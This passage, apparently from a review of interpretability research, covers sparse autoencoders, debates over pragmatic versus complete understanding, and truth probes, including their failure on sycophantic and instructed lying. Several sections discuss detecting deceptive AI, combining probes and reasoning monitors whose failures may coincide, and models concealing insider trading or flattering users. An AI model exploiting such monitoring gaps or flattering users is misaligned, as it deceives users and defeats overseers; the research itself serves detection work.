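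Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in the 2026 position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know but especially good at discovering ones they don't. Nanda draws the same distinction. For example, researchers using SAEs found, without setting out to look for it, that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing.

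### What partial understanding can guarantee

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) rejects an argument he used to believe, that interpretability offers a route to highly reliable safeguards because a deceptive model can give whatever answers its developers want but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation. He argues that interpretability has serious problems of its own even if models conceal nothing, including superposition and errors in its best tools. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Without major breakthroughs, he expects neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to achieve that for systems much more intelligent than people.

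He would therefore combine several imperfect checks with different weaknesses. Suppose that a probe and a monitor of written reasoning each miss 20 per cent of dangerous actions (the numbers are invented). If their failures are independent, 4 per cent of these actions will get past both, and about 0.03 per cent will get past five such checks. If the checks always fail on the same actions, five are no better than one. Real checks probably fall in between, so developers cannot multiply the rates to reach 99.9 per cent reliability. They would need to know how often the checks fail together, which is hard to measure for a kind of deception that nobody has seen yet.

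Nanda is not very confident in this forecast. He says he cannot predict what would happen if large numbers of AI systems did interpretability research, since they might inspect every SAE feature or find something better. He tells 80,000 Hours that he is now "a big convert to probes", a simple technique that he thinks works.

Samuel Marks, whose truth probes were described earlier, doubts that exhaustive understanding would be much more useful than rough understanding. In a comment on the DeepMind results, he argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague understanding should already help. He had worked on a classifier that relied on gender when making predictions from people's biographies. Even without labelled data that separate gender from the correct answer, a researcher who knows about this problem can remove the features that seem to concern gender.

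Marks hopes that similar methods could separate a mechanism that reports what the model thinks from one that reports what a human thinks. The engineers at the chemical store face this problem, because the stuck camera leaves them with no reliable labels. Collecting more labels would not help them, but a rough understanding of the two mechanisms could. The evidence for this is still weak, because Marks concedes that deleting certain words also worked well on the biographies, so that problem was easier than he had thought.

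### The objection that proxy tasks reward what is within reach

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the new approach combines two disadvantages. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but their methods have to compete with others that don't require it. Work then survives if it scores well enough, whether or not it produces understanding. In the essay's view, researchers should choose between understanding the model and improving the score.

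One effective way to get secrets out of current models is to make them begin an answer with words like "My secret is", but a commenter on the DeepMind post expects this to work less well as models get better at noticing the trick. Another commenter doubts that researchers can choose important work by its expected benefits at all, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

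*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case with the history of glass. Venetian craftsmen made lenses for spectacles, and Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope that impressed the Senate by showing distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau wants interpretability researchers to ask what thinking and belief are, even if the answers have no immediate use. But the story also supports the other side, because a practical trade produced the lenses, and the moons mattered partly as evidence in an existing dispute about the planets.

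The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can test understanding itself. For example, researchers who think they know why a model behaves badly can try to predict the smallest change to the prompt that will stop the behavior. The team also accepts some research driven by curiosity, but recommends checking after about two weeks whether it has led to anything testable. It admits that undirected research might produce more of the biggest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do.

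The team's leading example counts against any strict version of its rule. According to the same post, the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They had no target score. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, considers objective tasks more useful for checking a finding than for guiding the search, while the post recommends them for both, depending on the project.

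### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) goes further than Nanda. It compares neural networks to other complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People cannot fully explain even their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over another.

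The central argument is that an advanced model is probably too complex for a person to hold a full explanation of it in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, each a billion kilobytes, but an explanation that a person can hold in mind may have to fit into about one kilobyte, or a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could describe everything the model does, developers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. An explanation that covers only the main patterns leaves out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. Those cases account for much of the model's complexity, and they are often where the dangers arise.

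This is a strong argument against a complete explanation that fits in one paragraph, but Olah and Gao don't need one that short. The number of weights doesn't determine the length of the explanation. The small transformer that learned modular addition has thousands of weights, yet researchers can describe its method briefly. A language model contains far more information about the world, so its full description would have to be long. We can't tell from the model's size whether people could organise that description well enough to use it.

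The essay's other evidence is a series of disappointing results. Researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used different text. Maps that were supposed to show which parts of an image mattered to a classifier barely changed when researchers randomized some of its layers. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components of Chinchilla that performed one task, and their account worked less well after a slight change to the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from all this work have been close to zero.

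In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts disputes that kind of conclusion. He points out that a method for finding which inputs matter helped produce a leading image classifier in 2013, and that later discoveries about the internals of transformers led to better designs. These examples show that interpretability can be useful, but not that it can be complete. Each failure counts against a particular method and doesn't show that complete understanding is impossible. Repeated failures are some reason for pessimism, but the DeepMind team itself found it very hard to tell which flaws of SAEs were fundamental and which ones researchers could fix.

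### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying networks from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons. They cite the finding that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the overall organisation matters more than any individual part. They prefer representation engineering, a method that Zou, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2023.

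To study honesty, for example, researchers give a model many pairs of prompts, one telling it to answer honestly and the other dishonestly. They find the direction along which the differences in activations within pairs vary most, as in the simpler method that Burns and colleagues tested alongside CCS. They can use this direction as a probe and for steering without finding the circuit that computes honesty.

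The method is close to mass-mean probing and to the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the pragmatic and sceptical camps often use the same tools. The essay reports that representation engineering has made models more honest and more resistant to attack, and has removed some dangerous knowledge from them. But the method has the same problems as truth probes, since the direction it finds may represent obeying an instruction to be honest, or something else that differs between the prompts. A direction that summarises many examples can also miss an unusual case as easily as a simplified account of a circuit can.

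### What would show each side to be wrong

The DeepMind team says it cannot rule out that full reverse engineering would work with more time and investment. It would change its mind about a complicated method if that method solved an important proxy task better than simple ones and was practical to use on leading models. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues could also imagine returning to SAE research if researchers made significant progress on its core problems.

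Gao instead judges explanations by whether they can replace parts of a network without making it perform worse, so he would count a complete explanation of a model the size of GPT-1 as a major success even if it had no practical use. The DeepMind team wants to judge ambitious work by its results on tasks and would give such an explanation much less weight. Gao sets no deadline, but if explanations still scored zero on the strictest tests after years of better methods, that would be evidence against his programme.

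Hendrycks and Hiscott don't say what result would refute their view, but judging by their argument, it would take an explanation of a large model that people could use, that held up on new data, and that predicted the model's behaviour in edge cases. Explaining a small network would not be enough, because their claim is about what happens as systems grow. More failures would not prove them right, since a better method might always come later. Showing that complete understanding is unreachable would require an argument that covers every possible method, such as a proof that finding a complete explanation takes too much computation.

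## Whether there is one representation of truth or many

A truth probe can meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity if a model represents the truth of a historical fact, a sum and a flattering answer along one direction. If each has its own direction, the probe may fail without warning on a new kind of statement. Researchers have found evidence for both possibilities.

### Probes that fail on other tasks

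Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect mistakes in the answers that four models gave to questions from ten datasets. The probes worked best when they read the model at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For a version of Mistral-7B answering trivia questions, reading there instead of at the end of the text raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. But even these probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks they did no better than a simple measure based on the model's output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

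In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on each of seven datasets, which covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and compared the probes' directions. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For most pairs it was below 0.5. One of the few exceptions was a pair of factual-question datasets, where it was above 0.7 and probes transferred well from one to the other.

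According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25 per cent of their accuracy on other datasets. The team also found that probes trained on more than 40 datasets worked well across tasks.

Part of the conflict arises because the probes detect different things. Marks and Tegmark gave the model true and false statements, whereas Orgad and Azizian tried to detect whether the model's own answer was right. A probe can do fairly well at the second task by detecting how hard the question is. In the Mistral example, a probe applied at the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer, already had an AUROC of 0.76, so it could not have been detecting whether that answer was right. Signs of difficulty probably differ between trivia and mathematics, so the failure of these probes to transfer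 is weaker evidence for many representations of truth than it seems.

Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, where it did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh. The best combination they found of the directions from six separately trained probes still did worse. A probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the probes trained on single datasets, but adding the seven separate probes together worked about as well.

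An invented example illustrates why the last result matters. Suppose that a network represents truth for three kinds of statement in three separate places:

| Kind of statement | Activation if true | Activation if false |
|---|---|---|
| fact | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| sum | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| flattering answer | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) |

A probe trained on facts has the direction (1, 0, 0). It gives every sum a score of 0, so it does no better than chance on sums. A probe trained on both facts and sums has the direction (1, 1, 0) and classifies both perfectly, although the network has no common representation of them. This becomes visible only when the probe is tested on flattering answers, which all score 0. Accuracy on the kinds of statement a probe was trained on therefore cannot establish that a network has one representation of truth. The probe also has to work on a kind that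 was missing from its training data.

### The truthfulness spectrum

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a preprint from February 2026, tries to reconcile the two sets of results. It proposes that a network has some truth directions that work for all kinds of statement, some that work for several kinds and some that work for only one. A probe trained on one kind of statement may mix a general direction with a narrow one and then fail on other kinds, even though the general direction exists. Similarly, probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, although Bürger and colleagues found a direction that worked for both.

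The researchers tested five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" describes acceptable conduct. |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four sets, of about 1,200 statements each, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset. In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

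The same probes failed on two kinds of lying. One was sycophantic lying, which means telling users what they want to hear. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular option. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. For comparison, they used cases in which the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe cannot separate them by detecting agreement. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55, close to guessing, possibly because the expert sometimes persuaded the model, in which case its new answer was not a lie.

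In the other test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The researchers called this expectation-inverted lying, and they counted true statements as lies because the user had asked for false ones. A probe that detected literal truth would score close to 0, and one that detected whether the model was doing what the user expected would score close to 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they did neither reliably. A probe trained on these cases scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to classify them backwards.

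A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, including both kinds of lying. The researchers take this as evidence that general truth directions exist, but the invented example shows that a sum of separate directions could produce the same result.

As further evidence, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. Repeating this gave five perpendicular directions, each of which worked in every domain. The first was right 85 per cent of the time on logical statements and 100 per cent on a test in which a model conceals insider trading. After removing these and other shared directions, they could still find directions that worked for one kind of truth but were close to chance on the rest.

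A separate experiment erased everything that a linear probe could use to read one kind of truth. Probes trained on the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data. They also transferred to some of the remaining kinds but not others, depending on what had been erased. Different kinds of truth therefore appear to share some directions but not all. This is good evidence against completely separate representations, but weaker evidence for a direction common to every kind, because a network with several narrow directions for each kind would also have several sums of those directions that work on every kind.

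Vicidomini found a related pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On the harder of the two sets of facts, the direction along which true and false statements differed most scored 0.792, while a fitted linear probe scored 0.854. On a mixture that included questions about common misconceptions, the direction's score fell to 0.638, but the probe's fell only to 0.841. Both methods use a single direction, but the probe's can combine several others, which may be why its score fell less.

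### When different directions give the same readings

Two probes can point in very different directions and still rank statements similarly. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers that vary independently across statements, with variances of 9 and 1. Probe a has the direction (1, 1) and probe b has the direction (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, since their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0. But most of the variation is in the first number, which both probes weight equally, so their scores usually rise and fall together.

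*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore weights each part of the comparison by how much the activations vary there. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, the weighted measure, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, is

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

For the two probes above, this gives (9 − 1) / √(10 × 10) = 0.8, while the ordinary measure gives 0. The correction can be large in a real model, because almost all the variation in the researchers' data lay in fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions.

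The weighted measure predicted almost exactly how well a probe would do on another dataset. A straight line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98). Ordinary cosine similarity had an R² of 0.56 in the same study and 0.35 in the study by Azizian and colleagues.

The close fit is less surprising given that the weighted similarity of two probes equals the correlation between their scores on the test data. If one probe works well on that data, another whose scores correlate strongly with the first probe's scores should work well too. The measure also requires a probe trained on the new domain, so developers cannot use it to predict whether an existing probe will work where they have no labels.

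It does remove one argument for separate representations, that probes for different tasks have almost perpendicular directions. The transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues found do not depend on that argument and still need an explanation.

### What post-training and steering reveal

The failure on sycophancy may come partly from post-training. The researchers compared post-trained chat models with their base models. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59. The direction for sycophancy was also less similar to the directions for the other kinds of truth in the chat models.

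*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests that this shift could help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. The evidence is only a correlation, since the researchers did not move the directions back together and check whether the flattery decreased. In two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only when the researchers fitted the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights.

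Sycophancy may have several representations. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested five small datasets of sycophantic behaviour on Llama-3.2-3B. Probes transferred well within two groups of datasets but poorly between the groups. They then had the model play characters such as a flatterer, a blunt adviser, a whistleblower and a cover-up operator, and measured how its activations differed between characters. Probes restricted to a few of the resulting directions transferred better between many of the datasets, including between sycophancy and deception. Sycophancy and deception may share something about the kind of character the model is playing, which need not be a representation of truth.

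The spectrum researchers also steered Llama-8B along these directions while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured how steering changed the log ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

On average, domain-specific directions raised this number by 0.05, increasing the odds in favour of the right answer by about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, reducing those odds by about 7 per cent. The effects were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model was already confident of the right answer. Steering seldom had much effect when the model preferred the wrong answer.

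If the general direction were the model's main representation of truth, moving along it should have helped. The researchers suggest that it may be a sum of specific directions, and that only those specific directions affect the output. In that case, a general probe could be useful for monitoring but not for control. But the test favoured the specific directions, because it used factual questions and many of those directions came from factual datasets. The general direction also included variation related to sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A fairer comparison would also include steering on sycophantic answers and logical problems.

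### How the result depends on layer, task and instructions

All these comparisons depend on where in the network researchers take their readings. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used six factual tasks and three arithmetic ones, with more steps in the later tasks of each group. The right-hand column gives the part of Llama-3.1-8B in which a probe first worked well, or as well as it ever did:

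| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | The city of Paris is in France. | early to middle layers |
| F1 | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | early to middle layers |
| F2 | two statements like F0, joined by "and" | early to middle layers |
| F3 | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | early to middle layers |
| F4 | like F3, but with five cities | late layers |
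| F5 | like F4, but with six cities and two countries | late layers |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | late layers |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | late layers |
| A3 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | late layers |

The model can solve F3 by checking two facts separately, as in F2, although F3 looks like a counting task. F4 and F5 require it to keep count, and arithmetic requires it to compute the answer before it can judge the statement's answer.

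From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on F0 was almost perfect at classifying F0 statements. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on the negated statements of F1 was close to 0, so it classified nearly all of them backwards. A plausible explanation is that in these layers the network has computed whether the city and the country belong together but has not yet applied the word "not". "Paris" and "Australia" do not belong together, so the probe classifies the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same data also worked on negations.

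Bürger and colleagues based their two-dimensional account on one layer of each model, but the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues used, each explained about 33 per cent. In later layers, the general direction became dominant and the polarity-sensitive direction faded. The two dimensions therefore seem to be a stage in the computation rather than a fixed feature of how the model represents truth. A developer who reads a later layer may need only one direction for both affirmative and negated statements.

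But the stage may come at different depths in different models. Vicidomini found the near-complete reversal on negated statements at layer 14 of 28. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes still tended to get such statements backwards at the last layer of LLaMA-30B, although those probes were not linear.

Even at a later layer, probes trained on easier tasks did poorly on harder ones. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained information about whether the count was right, but the F3 probe could barely detect it. Performance started to fall once the list had three cities. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two-step problems scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

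Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions correctly. A model that cannot do a three-step calculation has no correct verdict for a probe to find, so some of these failures may come from a lack of ability rather than from a separate representation of truth. The harder statements were also longer, which could itself affect the activations.

Instructions also mattered. One version of the experiment gave the model each statement alone, and another put the question "Is the following correct?" before it. For simple facts, the directions from the two versions were almost perpendicular, and a probe trained on one version could fail on the other at some layers. The angle was measured with ordinary cosine similarity, which may exaggerate the difference, but the failures in transfer are real.

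Instructions that asked for a judgement also improved transfer between tasks. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0, F1 and F2 without instructions and 1.0 with them. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to the same facts without instructions, but reached 0.96 with them. Sums and statements about cities have little in common apart from being right or wrong, so this transfer is some of the best evidence for a shared direction.

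But when a model is prompted to judge whether a statement is correct, the probe may detect the "yes" or "no" the model is about to give. Probes trained with different instructions, some asking for "TRUE" or "FALSE" and others for "Yes" or "No", had very similar directions, so they probably didn't detect one particular word. They could still have detected a general tendency to approve or reject the statement.

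### Wording and statements that are neither true nor false

A probe can also transfer because two datasets share features of wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to measure this by comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input can predict. The useful result is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

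share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe scores 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9. If wording alone gives 0.1, the probe recovers 0.5 / 0.8, or about 63 per cent, of the gap between the wording score and the ceiling. If wording alone gives 0.5, the probe recovers only 25 per cent. Garg applied this test to four influential probing studies, on truth, geography, the board game Othello and user demographics. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

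This kind of check would help interpret *Correctness Is a Direction*, which reports that models with 1 to 8 billion parameters have separate directions for different kinds of correct answer. Each direction is the average difference between right and wrong answers over 50 questions. A direction derived from school science questions transferred well to biology and world history. In three smaller models, it improved accuracy on TruthfulQA's misconception questions by only 5 to 13 points over choosing the most probable answer, while a direction derived from TruthfulQA itself added 38 to 45 points. But the TruthfulQA direction could reflect differences in wording between the dataset's right and wrong answers, and the comparison with the model's output probabilities does not rule this out.

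The science direction also reduced accuracy by 11 to 27 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most natural continuation of a text. A natural continuation need not be true, so this is hardly evidence of a second kind of truth. The study's other evidence for separate directions is that no cosine similarity was above about 0.31, but the study used ordinary cosine similarity, which can make similar probes look unrelated.

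Small changes in wording can also make a probe fail, even when the kind of truth stays the same. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Haller and colleagues, *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle*, which tested probes on corrupted versions of statements. It found them more fragile than earlier work had suggested and concluded that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. A probe that fails on a new topic may therefore be failing because the statements take an unfamiliar form. Researchers would need to vary form and topic separately to determine which one causes the failure.

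Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a multi-class probe that reads the activations of many tokens instead of only the last one. It allows for statements that are neither true nor false, such as, perhaps, a claim about an invented city. The usual transfer tests include only true and false statements, so a probe could pass them all and still label such a claim "true". A general truth probe would have to identify these cases in every domain, as well as rank true statements above false ones.

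### The result that would decide it

In the most informative experiment, researchers would train a probe on many kinds of statement and test it on a kind left out of the training data. They would repeat this with, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 kinds in the training data. The kinds would have to differ in the reasoning they require, since forty collections of trivia would not test generality. Researchers would also need to choose the layer and the instructions in advance, check that the model can answer the questions, and measure how much of the result they could predict from wording alone.

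If the network has a common representation of truth, adding more kinds of statements to a probe's training data should bring its score on a left-out kind close to that of a probe trained on that kind. If the network has only separate representations, the score should level off well below that. The existing results fit either possibility. Azizian and colleagues' probes failed after training on six other datasets, while Liu and colleagues' probes succeeded after training on more than 40, but the two studies used different data.

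Sycophantic lying would be the best kind to leave out of a probe's training data, because probes trained on ordinary statements do so badly on it. If a probe trained without examples of it could still detect it reliably, researchers could steer the model along the same direction. If steering made the model return to its original answers when an expert disagreed, that would be strong evidence that the model uses one representation of truth for both factual statements and sycophantic ones.

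## Whether models represent evidence and justification or only verdicts

A truth direction that worked for every kind of statement would still give only a verdict. In the poverty example, the model represents the 15 per cent rate as true because thousands of forum posts repeated the figure. A developer who read "true" from its activations could not tell whether the figure came from forum posts or a census. To test whether a network represents anything about its evidence, researchers vary the evidence and look at what changes.

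### How a premise changes the reading

Evidence in the prompt is the easiest kind to study, because experimenters can add it, deny it or remove it. Schouten and colleagues did this with two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of the open model OLMo-7B, one of them instruction-tuned. In an example from one of their datasets, which came from school science, the prompt contains a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and a proposed answer, December or June. The researchers compared a probe's reading for the proposed answer without the premise, P(H), with its reading when the premise came first, P(H given Q).

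The premise changed the readings in the right direction, even for probes trained on prompts without premises. With one such mass-mean probe on Llama-2-7B, the average reading was 0.49 without a premise, 0.71 after a premise that supported the answer and 0.31 after one that contradicted it. At every layer, any probe that classified the answers better than chance also seemed to respond to the premise. The probes therefore cannot isolate what the model's verdict would have been without the evidence.

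To test whether models use premises consistently, Schouten and colleagues defined several error scores. These invented readings show how the scores work:

| Text before the proposed answer | Reading | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | |
| a supporting premise | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| the same premise, described as incorrect | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| random letters | 0.65 | +0.15 |

The supporting premise has an effect of 0.30, and the scores divide errors by that effect. Random letters should have no effect, so their effect of 0.15 is all error, which gives a score of 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. Another score is calculated the same way for an unrelated premise.

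When the prompt describes the premise as incorrect, the right response depends on whether the model relies on that description or on its own judgement of the premise. If it relies on the description, the reading should not rise, so the rise of 0.10 is an error of 0.33. If it relies on its own judgement, the word "incorrect" should make no difference, so the gap of 0.20 between the two readings is an error of 0.67. These expectations conflict, so no model can have zero error on both. Another score counts premises that move the reading in the wrong direction.

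Irrelevant text had a large effect on the probes' readings. For the mass-mean probe above, random letters changed the reading 0.68 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise changed it 0.79 times as much. Training a probe on prompts with premises reduced these figures to 0.51 and 0.61. The 13-billion-parameter model was not consistently better. Both measures ignore the direction of the change, so part of the effect may be noise. Still, a developer who sees a reading change after a new document arrives cannot assume that the document's content caused it.

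Readings from the later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo depended more on whether the prompt labeled a premise correct or incorrect. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

In the intervention described earlier, Schouten and colleagues moved the model's representation of a premise along the truth direction, and the reading for the conclusion shifted with it by at most about ten percentage points. The verdict on one statement therefore partly determines the verdict on another, as one would expect if the model treated the premise as a reason. But the experimenters already knew which premise to move, and one cannot tell from the reading for the conclusion which premise influenced it.

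Context also changes the truth direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, had models write one text in support of a statement and another against it. To get a truth vector for each statement, they subtracted the activation just before the false text from the activation just before the true one. They repeated this with a relevant passage in the prompt and compared the directions and lengths of the two vectors.

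In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and became closer in direction in the middle layers, but never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. Context also usually lengthened the vector in the middle layers, which means it moved the activations for true and false texts further apart. In the last layer, the separation grew on seven of eight datasets in Llama-3.1-8B, but results for the other models were mixed.

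These changes show that context affects the network's internal state, but they are hard to interpret as a measure of evidence. A longer vector could reflect more evidence or only a more emphatic passage. For any given statement, the true text also always takes the same side, for or against, so the vector includes the difference between two instructions. To study a model's estimate of how much evidence it has, researchers need a task in which the correct amount is known exactly.

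### Content and weight

Tossing a coin of unknown bias is such a task. If every bias is equally likely at the start, and k of the first n tosses are heads, an ideal observer gives the next toss a probability of heads of

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses gives 2/4, and twenty heads in forty give 21/42. Both are 0.5, but new evidence changes them by different amounts:

| Evidence so far | Probability of heads | After one more head | After ten more heads |
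|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 tosses | 0.5 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| 20 heads in 40 tosses | 0.5 | 22/43 = 0.51 | 31/52 = 0.60 |

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the prediction is worth. A probe for the probability of heads could recover the content perfectly without distinguishing the two rows. Measuring the weight requires adding new observations and seeing how far the answer moves.

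The researchers gave a model old observations with a proportion π of heads, then m new ones with a proportion κ. They varied both proportions and fitted the model's answers to

answer = c + aπ + Sκ

Here a is how much the answer still depends on the old evidence, S is how much it depends on the new evidence, and c is a constant. The weight is

w = m · a / S

An ideal observer with 64 old and 16 new observations has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, where the total of 82 includes 2 for the starting assumption about the coin. The weight is 16 × 64/16 = 64, which matches the number of old observations. If a model had a = 0.4 and S = 0.32, its old evidence would count as 16 × 0.4/0.32 = 20 observations. If a model's probabilities are all too low by the same factor, a and S shrink by that factor too, so the weight stays the same.

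Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave the old evidence either as a record, such as "H T H H", or as a summary that stated the number of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat these as the same evidence. The models answered one of two questions, how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how likely heads was on the next toss, which should also make no difference. These are the weights that five of the models gave to 64 observations:

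| Model | Next hundred, record | Next hundred, summary | Next toss, record | Next toss, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, 64 observations counted as 20 to 53 when presented as a record and as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

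The researchers also made a simpler comparison that doesn't use the fitted equation. In the six models they ran themselves, they chose records and summaries of 64 observations that had led to almost the same estimate, then added the same 16 observations to each. In four models, the estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In a fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. In the sixth, Qwen3-32B, it moved about as far after either, but for only one of the two questions.

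The format of the new evidence mattered too. When the researchers put the 16 new outcomes on the same line as the record of 64, instead of under a separate heading, the new outcomes barely affected three models' predictions of the next one. The estimates moved about twice as far when the researchers gave the new outcomes as a count as when they wrote them out. In the three smallest models, a summary of 64 observations often carried little more weight than a summary of 8.

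### Whether the evidence is lost or read again

Li and colleagues conclude that these models represent an answer without the evidence behind it. In their account, a model doesn't store a count of its observations. It makes a new estimate from the tokens in its context each time it answers, and the weight of the evidence is whatever that estimate recovers.

If this is right, an answer that researchers insert directly into the activations should have little weight, because no evidence in the context supports it. Li and colleagues tested this by steering. They took the average difference in activations between records with 75 and 25 per cent heads and added it once, near the end of a record of 16 observations. Then they added 16 more observations and measured how much of the inserted difference remained. For a natural record of this length, an ideal observer would keep 18/34, or 53 per cent,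 of the difference.

| Model | Natural difference that remained | Inserted difference that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | at most 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | at most 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 34 to 61% |

In the two smaller models, the new evidence must have removed the inserted answer, because a neutral passage of the same length, about a town library, did not. This fits the account well. The result for Qwen3.8-27B does not fit, because the inserted answer lasted longer than a natural one. Three of every four layers in this model use a running internal state instead of ordinary attention to earlier tokens, and this state may carry the inserted answer forward. But the layer design may not be the reason, since Qwen3.8-27B is the only model tested with that design and is also newer than the others.

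Other experiments support the account more consistently. Adding the difference between long and short records to a short record did not make it count as a long one. Neither did copying the activations at the end of a record of 64 observations into a record of 8. In Qwen3.8-27B, the record of 8 was worth about 2 observations after this transplant, while a real record of 64 was worth 21. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the first 48 outcomes of a record of 64. The belief kept 29 per cent of its weight, close to the quarter of the record that remained. The network had access to the first 48 outcomes when it processed the last 16, so the last 16 could have carried the full count forward, but they evidently carried little of it.

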